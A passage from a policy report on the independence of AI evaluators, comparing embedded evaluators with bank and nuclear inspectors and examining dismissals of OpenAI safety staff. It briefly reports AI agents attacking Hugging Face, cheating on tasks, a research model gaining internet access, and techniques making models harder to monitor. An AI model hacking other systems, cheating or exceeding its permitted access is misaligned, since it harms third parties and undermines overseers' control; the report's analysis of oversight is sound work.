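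In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Readers could not check much of this because, according to the report's opening note, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster.

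OpenAI's Sam Altman had made a similar promise on the same day as Amodei. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz approves of the choices and is glad that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but points out that the agreements fall short of employee-level access.

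Amodei compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors. In the United States, government examiners work full-time inside the largest banks. A second model is the resident inspector, an employee of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who is stationed at a nuclear power plant. Both have powers that METR lacks:

| | Bank examiner | Nuclear resident inspector | Embedded AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
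| Employer | Government | Government | A nonprofit or company |
| Can the company end the arrangement? | No | No | Yes |
| What can follow from a bad finding? | An order to stop the practice, or a fine | A fine or a shutdown order | A published report, after redaction |
| Main rule against getting too close | Senior examiners may not join the bank for a year after leaving | The inspector moves on after at most seven years | Whatever policy the evaluator adopts |

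Even legal powers do not guarantee that a regulator will stay independent of the companies it oversees. In 2009 the New York Federal Reserve asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision of banks, and he found that its staff had deferred too much to the banks before the financial crisis. An evaluator with fewer powers and no rule about staff changing jobs will probably find it harder to stay independent.

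### Too hostile, or too friendly?

The pledges made METR important enough to draw attacks from two directions. The Foundation for Freedom Online, an American group that campaigns against what it sees as censorship, published *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) nine days after Amodei's essay. It describes a self-reinforcing system in which safety organisations interpret alarming incidents, philanthropists pay journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear creates demand for more evaluators. It complains that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that gets more than half its money from the federal government.

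This accusation is more about ideology than delay. The foundation mainly fears that people who once tried to police social media will gain power over what AI systems say. But METR's reports on OpenAI and Anthropic were about break-ins, cheating and the speed of research, and the chief executive's opinion on immigration has no bearing on whether 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. The article is stronger when it objects that the people who define the danger are also proposed as its official judges. An organisation that studies catastrophic risk needs such risks to exist to keep attracting donors.

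The obstructionist label appears even less clearly in what officials told Axios. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives see the existing evaluators as too closely tied to the leading companies. Others also singled out individuals at METR for their ties to effective altruism. One White House official thought the companies had the most expertise and could look after themselves, saying "these people are not 12-year-olds". If that is right, outside evaluators are unnecessary, which is a different objection from calling them obstructive.

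In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, makes the capture charge outright. Gyges answers "No", arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and present only for as long as Anthropic allows. Joe Bak-Coleman, a scientist who studies collective behaviour, extends the charge to the whole field in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). He says billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three.

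The evidence about money is real but indirect. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of work on AI safety, and its main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center while METR was still part of it. METR has mostly cut that tie, but Gyges traces $10 million of its recent funding to a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had paid for. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but concedes that this cannot be proved.

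Both sets of critics cite these donors as evidence, but they should expect the donors to influence evaluators in opposite directions. A donor with a stake in Anthropic loses money if an evaluator holds the company back, while a donor who wants all AI slowed down would welcome that. The same donor could have both motives, so we can't infer an evaluator's bias from a list of its donors.

Other evaluators depend more directly on people at the companies. The nonprofit Transluce discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that personal donations from Anthropic employees made up 32 per cent of its revenue in 2025, and those from OpenAI employees another 6 per cent. The donors attached no conditions, but Transluce would have to replace nearly a third of its income if a report offended Anthropic's employees and they stopped giving.

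Free tokens are a smaller problem than Gyges suggests. They are worth a lot of money, but METR uses them for research and, as Gyges accepts, would never resell them. Donors could in principle give METR another $400,000 for credits, but they couldn't replace its access to OpenAI's transcripts.

The capture charge is strongest on personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Curi reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined after the investigation ended. The timing is relevant, but an accountant in the same position would also have to disclose when discussions about the board seat began.

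AI companies and safety officials argue more generally that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at the companies are well suited to evaluating their models. Very few people can indeed read a thousand transcripts of a hacking attempt and understand what went wrong, and most of them know one another. This explains why the ties exist, but it doesn't show that they are harmless.

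Gyges is also right that METR has little power over Anthropic. METR can publish or walk away, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Gyges also calls Amodei's comparison with bank regulation a malicious lie and says METR became complicit by not correcting it. The comparison was poor, but nothing Gyges presents shows an intention to deceive, and METR had explained years earlier that it was not an auditor.

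METR's publications are better evidence of whether it is biased than its connections are. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. An organisation determined to slow AI down would be unlikely to publish that. But the review also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, a finding that would be awkward for an ally of the company to publish.

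The finding that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast is harder to interpret. It embarrassed the company's chief executive, who had just called for a slower pace, but it also appeared a few weeks before the company planned to go public, and investors may have read it as good news.

METR's record therefore fits neither accusation well. The footnote in the OpenAI report suggests that if METR favors either side, it favors the companies, at least in its wording.

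### What the evaluators' own rules require

METR, Transluce, Apollo and other organisations have tried to answer the charge of capture by setting common rules through the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of a dozen members that Transluce founded and chairs. In December 2025 the forum issued AEF-1, a standard whose full title begins "Minimum Operating Conditions". It includes a checklist for evaluators to complete.

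Bak-Coleman went through it in a second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). Four of its provisions matter most for independence:

| Part of AEF-1 | What it requires | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The company under evaluation has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | Control by a competitor of that company |
| 2.3 | The evaluator publishes and follows a policy on conflicts of interest | A weak policy |
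| 2.4(3) | The evaluator discloses any stake in it that a competitor of the company holds | Stakes in AI companies that the evaluator's donors hold |
| 2.4(5) | The evaluator discloses whether staff on the project also work for the company or a direct competitor | Recent jobs, past consulting and job offers |

The gap in the last row has already come up in practice. One member of METR's team at Anthropic was discussing a job with the company during the assessment. METR correctly answered "no" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment but disclosed the talks anyway, which is how Bak-Coleman learned of them. A less candid evaluator could have completed the checklist truthfully without mentioning the talks.

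Scientific journals closed this gap long ago. *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests that arose in the four years before an author submits a paper. AEF-1 could copy that rule. It also has a general clause on disclosing any potential conflict relevant to the evaluation, which a conscientious reader would take to cover a job offer. Specific questions are still better, because people are bad at noticing their own conflicts.

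A competitor could plausibly control an evaluator, since developers already invest in them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its four assessors. If Anthropic still has the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not stop it from doing the work. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and small investors usually don't control the companies they invest in. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let people with similar ties on their medical guideline panels discuss a recommendation but not vote on it.

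As Bak-Coleman also notes, no disclosure rule can deal with the hope of future access. The forum's open letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, goes further than AEF-1 because it also makes demands of the companies. Its signatories disagree on much else about AI but evidently agree that evaluators need protection from the companies. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI could wipe out humanity, Arvind Narayanan, who doubts it, and Joy Buolamwini, who is known for exposing bias in face recognition.

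The letter's first condition is that evaluators be independent. Companies should not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings, and evaluators should have full control over what they write. Accenture appears not to meet this condition. In December 2025 it and Anthropic announced a partnership under which about 30,000 Accenture employees would train to use Claude. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but the partnership seems to be significant business. METR's changes of emphasis after OpenAI's comments also seem to be in tension with full editorial control, though METR made them voluntarily.

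The second condition is that companies should admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them disagree in public. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do this.

The third is about openness. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to a company's board, and companies should redact only what they must to protect things like intellectual property, privacy and security, and only for a limited time. Anthropic's reason for its redactions could fall under intellectual property. But when a company removes most of the best evidence, readers have to rely on the evaluator's judgement, and the critics dispute whether the evaluator can be trusted.

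The fourth condition is protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. METR's donors give it some of this, but nothing yet protects its access to developers' models.

Finally, evaluators should see whatever a company's own senior risk assessors see, and be able to speak to staff privately. METR came closer to this at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Even so, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. The letter includes no condition about how much influence the findings should have.

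### How much delay have evaluators caused?

The published accounts of METR's work describe no model that came out later because of outside evaluators, though such delays would be expected if evaluators obstructed AI development. For most of METR's history, the evaluators were the ones under pressure. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that external evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. An evaluator who receives a finished model shortly before a fixed release date has little chance to delay the release.

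Embedding evaluators has not visibly changed this. Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its old rate while METR's staff were in the building. Evaluators use up some of their interviewees' time, and collecting data for them takes some work, but 15 interviews can't have slowed a company of thousands by much.

The companies themselves, meanwhile, stopped work several times in 2026:

| Company | What it paused or delayed | For how long |
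|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve |

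Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that Anthropic had also reported slowing some reinforcement learning by September.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI attributes its September pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. Both companies made the decision themselves. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, so even these pauses may have slowed progress only slightly.

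METR may have had some indirect influence on OpenAI's decision to pause. Its staff had been at OpenAI three times before the August announcement and had given the company two private reports. OpenAI might have paused anyway, since it already knew that its agents had attacked another company. If METR's findings contributed, they helped OpenAI's managers see a danger in their own systems, and the managers then chose the delay themselves with better information.

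The charge of obstruction could become more plausible. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to verify that companies keep their promises to slow down. An evaluator in that role would be helping to enforce a slowdown, even if it had no opinion on whether the slowdown was wise. Cotra thinks this puts "the cart before the horse", because nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She would rather companies publish their evidence first, so that outsiders can argue about what it means.

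### New names and an audit law

The British and American governments' own AI testing institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The British institute also announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used in the name of national security, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

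The network that connects these institutes followed, changing its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (July 2026) explains that the network had "re-focused its work" on the science of evaluation, and presents testing as a way to "support confident adoption" of AI. This appeals to pragmatic legitimacy, which rests on the audience's own interests. It seems a sensible response to the obstructionist label, but a body with a duty to support adoption may find it awkward to publish a result that discourages it.

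In July 2026, Illinois passed a law requiring large developers of frontier models to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. It was the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A developer that disliked its auditor's report would still need an audit the following year, which would put auditors in a stronger position than METR is in now.

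It is less clear what these audits will involve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. An Illinois audit at the lowest level might improve a developer's reputation more than it improves safety. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) also warns that badly designed assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

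Much will depend on who chooses the auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that companies currently either test their own systems or choose the outsiders who do.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor

The best evidence on this question comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. They had to have their pollution audited every year, and each hired and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*.

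The researchers randomly put about half of 473 factories under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some of the factories, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

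Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the limit. The factories also cut their pollution, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

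Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported honestly where the fund paid them and falsely where the factory did. This suggests that hiring people of good character may not be enough to secure honest evaluations, and that Gyges and Bak-Coleman are right to look at the structure. Personal ties also seem to matter less than who controls the next contract.

METR has removed one part of the problem by refusing fees. But AI companies can still decide whether METR comes back, just as the factory owners in Gujarat decided whether an auditor returned the following year. Assigning evaluators at random would take that power away. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that companies pay into a common fund.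 The second plan would start the fund through the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' own association, so someone else would have to control the money for the fund to resemble the one in Gujarat.

The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the repeat measurements or the pay. Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified auditors, and AI has only a handful. The auditors in Gujarat were measuring something with a legal limit and a true value that a second technician could check. In AI, a second team could repeat a test of how often a model completes a hacking task, and a fund could pay a bonus for accurate results, but this would not work for an estimate of the chance that a model will escape human control.

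## How safety staff and independent directors fare inside companies

An outside evaluator needs someone inside the company who can find the data and answer questions. During METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, that person was Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's safety staff. About a month after METR published its report, OpenAI fired him and two colleagues. Three years earlier, most of the directors who had dismissed OpenAI's chief executive lost their seats within days. Research on less famous workplaces suggests other explanations for both cases, though they look like punishment for caution.

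### Working against a launch date

In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd described the first "ethics owners", employees whom Silicon Valley companies had made responsible for ethics. These employees had to fit their work to their colleagues' common beliefs that talented people should judge their own work, that technology can solve most problems, and that a company can only do what the market rewards. These beliefs leave room for an ethics owner to ask for a missing test, but not to argue that a profitable product should not exist.

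For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues interviewed about 25 people whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Managers rewarded teams for meeting numerical targets, and ethics is hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships they relied on to persuade one team after another. Ali and colleagues concluded that people took a considerable personal risk when they raised a problem, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

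Ordinary engineers seem to have little more power. David Widder and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, collected the ethical concerns of 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees on five continents. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether an industry should exist. Engineers could often see a problem but not fix it, and some kept quiet because they could not afford to lose their jobs.

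An older study of ordinary workplaces is more relevant to the obstructionist label. In 2003 Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in various industries, and 85 per cent recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Their most common reason was fear that others would label them or think badly of them, so people can be silenced by fear of a label that no one has yet given them. But these employees feared being known as complainers, a reputation people can get by objecting to anything.

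Staff who want to be heard learn to avoid sounding like critics. In *Tactics of Soft Resistance in User Experience Professionals' Values Work*, Richmond Wong (2021) described designers at large technology companies who presented ethical concerns as business ones, such as keeping users' trust. Wong called this soft resistance because it works within the company's priorities and partly reinforces them. A designer who always argues from the company's interests also has little argument against harms that wouldn't hurt the company.

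These studies are all more than three years old, and most of the AI ethics staff in them dealt with matters such as privacy or bias in existing products. Safety staff at today's leading AI developers have some advantages over them, because their skills are scarce and several of the developers' chief executives say publicly that the danger is real. Comparable interview studies of these employees are hard to find, so the later evidence consists mostly of letters, resignations and news reports, which cover people who clashed with a company more fully than those who got on well there.

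*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to OpenAI on 29 October. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this account is right, the launch schedule was reason enough to overrule the two employees, and nobody needed to call them doomers.

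OpenAI has also reorganised its staff, much as the companies in the earlier interviews did. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company broke up a team it had created in 2024 to promote its mission of benefiting humanity, and moved the seven members elsewhere. That may have weakened their influence, but the report doesn't suggest the move was a punishment.

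Another case from early 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a dismissal. According to the American radio station KFGO, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive after she had opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The fact that she was fired after objecting to the release is consistent with both accounts.

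### Factories and banks

Other industries have employed people to prevent accidents and losses for much longer than AI companies have. David Provan, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae study safety professionals, who try to keep workers from being hurt in industries such as construction and energy. The title of their 2018 interview study, *Benefactor or Burden*, describes the two ways colleagues can see safety professionals. In their 2017 review, *Bureaucracy, influence and beliefs*, they found that a safety professional's influence depends on relationships with managers as well as on formal position. A professional who is close to managers learns more and can persuade them more easily, but may find it harder to disagree with them. Embedded evaluators of AI face the same trade-off.

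In later work, Provan and Rae distinguished "safety work" from "the safety of work". Safety work includes audits, training records and forms that show a company is managing its risks. The safety of work is whether people avoid injury. A safety department can do a lot of safety work without making injuries less likely, and colleagues then have some reason to call it a burden. An AI company's safety staff would deserve the same complaint if they delayed a model to finish a report that could not change anyone's decision.

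Bank risk officers have a job closer to that of AI safety staff, because they have to restrain colleagues who earn money by taking risks. Paul Moore, head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, warned that its sales culture was out of control. He lost his job in 2004, and HBOS came close to collapse in 2008. Moore told a parliamentary committee that he had felt like a man in a rowing boat trying to slow an oil tanker. HBOS said it had removed his post in a reorganisation. It hired KPMG, its own auditor, to investigate his allegations, and KPMG did not support him.

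Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli looked beyond single cases in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), a study of more than 70 of the largest American bank holding companies. They built an index of how much standing risk managers had at each bank. It combined the following measures:

| What the index covers | Measures |
|---|---|
| The chief risk officer's position | Whether the bank has one, and whether that person is an executive |
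| The chief risk officer's pay | Whether it is among the bank's five highest, and how it compares with the chief executive's |
| The board's risk committee | Whether an independent member has banking experience, and how often the committee meets |

Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it. Their shares also lost less, on average, on their worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year, which is how Ellul and Yerramilli measured extreme risk. Between 1995 and 2010, banks with a higher index in one year also tended to have less of this risk in the next.

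We would expect this if respected risk officers prevent losses, but also if cautious banks are more likely to respect their risk officers. Suppose that risk officers have no effect on losses and that half of all banks are cautious. Of the cautious banks, 80 per cent give their risk officer high standing and 10 per cent suffer heavy losses in a crisis. Of the reckless banks, 20 per cent give the officer high standing and 50 per cent suffer heavy losses. Heavy losses will still hit only 18 per cent of the banks with a high-standing officer (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50), compared with 42 per cent of the others.

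Some evidence suggests that banks do differ in this lasting way. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and René Stulz found in 2012 that banks whose shares did badly in the 1998 crisis also tended to do badly a decade later. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes any difference that never changes. But a new chief executive might promote the risk officer and cut back risky lending in the same year, and the officer would then wrongly appear responsible for the safer loans. Banks might also hire powerful risk officers because they are about to take bigger risks, which could make the officers look less effective than they are.

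Risk officers can also gain influence without a higher rank. Matthew Hall, Anette Mikes and Yuval Millo followed risk managers at two large British banks and reported in 2015 that the risk managers became influential partly by making tools that other managers wanted to use in their own decisions. AI safety staff could similarly build a monitor that also helps engineers find bugs. It is harder to dismiss safety staff as blockers when many of their colleagues use their software, although this doesn't help when they recommend stopping a launch.

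### The directors who dismissed Sam Altman

Directors can act without persuading anyone first. On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who researched AI policy at Georgetown University. They said Altman had hindered the board's oversight by not being "consistently candid" with it. They gave no examples and did not say that he was developing AI too fast.

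Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had changed his mind, signed it too. Within five days the board agreed to bring Altman back, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep a seat.

The directors stayed silent, so other people explained what they had done. The investor Vinod Khosla wrote in The Information that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" could have set back the world's path to the benefits of AI. Two of the directors did have ties to the movement. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and McCauley had served on the board of an effective altruist charity. Shortly before the dismissal, Toner had also co-written a paper that praised Anthropic for holding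 back a chatbot, and Altman had complained to her about it. Employees also wrote in their letter that the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That is defensible for a nonprofit whose stated duty was to humanity rather than to investors, but it sounded like a wish to stop AI.

The directors gave different reasons. In a May 2024 interview on *The TED AI Show*, Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board and misrepresented what was happening at the company. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever, testifying in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, confirmed that he had written a long memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". His testimony became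 public in 2025.

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events around Altman's firing. According to OpenAI's summary in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct did not make his removal necessary. The new chairman, Bret Taylor, cited this review when he answered Toner's criticisms. The two sides disagree about whether Altman should have been fired, but both reject the claim that the directors fired him to slow AI down. Safety was involved indirectly, because directors can't check whether a company is being careful if they can't rely on what its chief executive tells them.

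The threat of a mass departure explains most of the outcome. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make anyone work for his successor. Many employees owned a stake in the company, and the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of their shares that valued it at about $86 billion. They accused the directors in a letter of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". Employees could make this complaint about the board's conduct without thinking that safety was an obstacle.

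The label may have played a part in who lost their seats. Fortune (2024) describes the three directors who did as focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. D'Angelo, who had voted with them but was not associated with effective altruism, stayed. If the vote alone had disqualified people, he should have gone too. But he also led much of the negotiation over Altman's return, and the company had a practical reason to keep one director who knew what had happened. Four people are too few to separate these explanations.

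Opposing managers does not always harm a director. Wei Jiang, Hualin Wan and Shan Zhao (2016) studied individual votes by independent directors of listed Chinese companies, which had to disclose dissent. Directors who dissented later received more seats on other boards. They had objected openly to particular proposals, so outsiders could judge their reasons. OpenAI's directors explained far less when they took the much bigger step of firing Sam Altman in 2023.

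### Three dismissals in October 2026

The second OpenAI case concerns employees, who can lose their jobs without a vote. Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni all worked on safety. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that news of their dismissals came out on 1 October, when OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it added that there had been a breach of trust. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

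The day before that second statement, the three had published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking to the press and said they had acted within the company's norms as they then stood. Together with their posts on social media, the letter gives a different story for each of them:

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason for the dismissal, according to the researcher | Defence |
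|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Research on monitoring models; technical contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | Co-leading work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | She had accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive message by accident |
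| Balesni | Evaluations, and talks between companies about keeping models possible to monitor | He had put safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents |

Balesni gives the reason he believes he was fired, while Korbak and Wang give the reasons they say the company told them. OpenAI has not confirmed any of these reasons. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face attack.

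A possible leak made the company's suspicions more serious. On 1 September, The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that could make such models harder to monitor. Safety staff rely heavily on a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering, because people and other AI systems can read it for signs of trouble. Korbak and colleagues say they had no reason to leak the story, since it undermined their efforts to get rival companies to agree on limits. This is plausible but not proof, because someone who wanted such limits might also hope that publicity would help.

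Three weeks later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). Some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in chats on the messaging app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI considered the app unapproved but said that its use was not the only reason for the firings. Greenblatt then worked at Redwood Research, which had helped METR investigate the attack at OpenAI's invitation.

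OpenAI had good reason to worry about secrets. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. Disappearing messages also make it impossible to check afterwards what someone shared, which protects guilty employees but leaves innocent ones without evidence to clear themselves. But many security-conscious people use such messages routinely, and OpenAI has not publicly described what information the three researchers mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell whether dismissal was proportionate.

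OpenAI had fired two safety researchers in a similar dispute in 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* identified them as Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, and described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said he had refused to sign the employees' letter demanding the old board's resignation and had written a memo about problems he saw at the company. Two such disputes may look like a pattern of punishing dissent, but we would also expect them if OpenAI enforced its rules honestly, because safety staff know valuable secrets and have more reason than most employees to talk to outsiders.

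The House Democrats asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. It would be equally useful to know how the company has treated people in other departments who broke the same rules, such as any engineer who used Signal to discuss work with a supplier.

There is little sign of the obstructionist label in this case. OpenAI accused the three of breaking rules, and its public statements did not accuse them of trying to hold the company back. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which used a term Wang had coined. Altman had also endorsed a slower pace, and OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in the same weeks. Wanting AI to develop more slowly was therefore a common opinion at OpenAI and could not by itself have singled anyone out for dismissal.

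Some suspicion remains that Balesni's work led to his dismissal. The letter includes a request that OpenAI not go ahead with any development that makes models harder to monitor, and an agreement between companies might have kept it from using a profitable technique. A manager could have seen this as obstruction, and in a narrow sense it was. But a manager who fired him for that reason would have been protecting the company's interests, without necessarily believing he was a doomer or an enemy of progress. On the public evidence, OpenAI's distrust and its power to dismiss people without explanation are enough to explain his dismissal.

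### Did the firings silence anyone?

Korbak and colleagues mainly complain that the dismissals have had a chilling effect, making former colleagues afraid to speak. They argue that if OpenAI can fire people in October for conduct that was normal in September, everyone has to guess what is allowed. The dismissals could have this effect even if OpenAI had good reasons for them, because employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong have to avoid anything that might resemble it, including useful conversations with evaluators.

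The letter is weak evidence of how many people have fallen silent. Its writers had already left, they were defending their own conduct, and the colleagues they were in touch with may not be typical. They also wrote that until the firings, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. People who left earlier remembered OpenAI differently. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that people trying to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. Miles Brundage, who had led a team preparing for AGI, left in October 2024 after six years and wrote that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research (Fortune, 2024).

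The culture may have become more open between 2024 and 2026, or these people may have wanted to say different things. A published paper is riskier for a company than an argument in a meeting. Brundage also wanted to leave for a reason unrelated to fear. He thought people often dismissed industry warnings about AI as hype, so he expected to be more convincing from outside.

The clearest evidence that OpenAI's rules discouraged criticism is that, until May 2024, departing employees who refused to sign agreements not to criticise the company risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox revealed it. A month later, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind said in a letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories gave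 few details. OpenAI replied to the letter that it supported rigorous debate and had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

Researchers can measure a chilling effect by what people stop doing. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped after June 2013, when the world learned how widely the American government monitored the internet. OpenAI's directors could make a similar comparison by using company records to count the safety concerns that staff raised, the calls to the hotline and the messages to approved evaluators in the months before and after October 2026. A fall would be better evidence that people were afraid than anyone has now, though it could also mean that there were fewer problems to report.

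Korbak and colleagues worried in the letter that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR, but this has not happened. OpenAI's November agreements cover both METR and Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to start. But without employee-level access, these evaluators depend even more on employees who are willing to talk to them.

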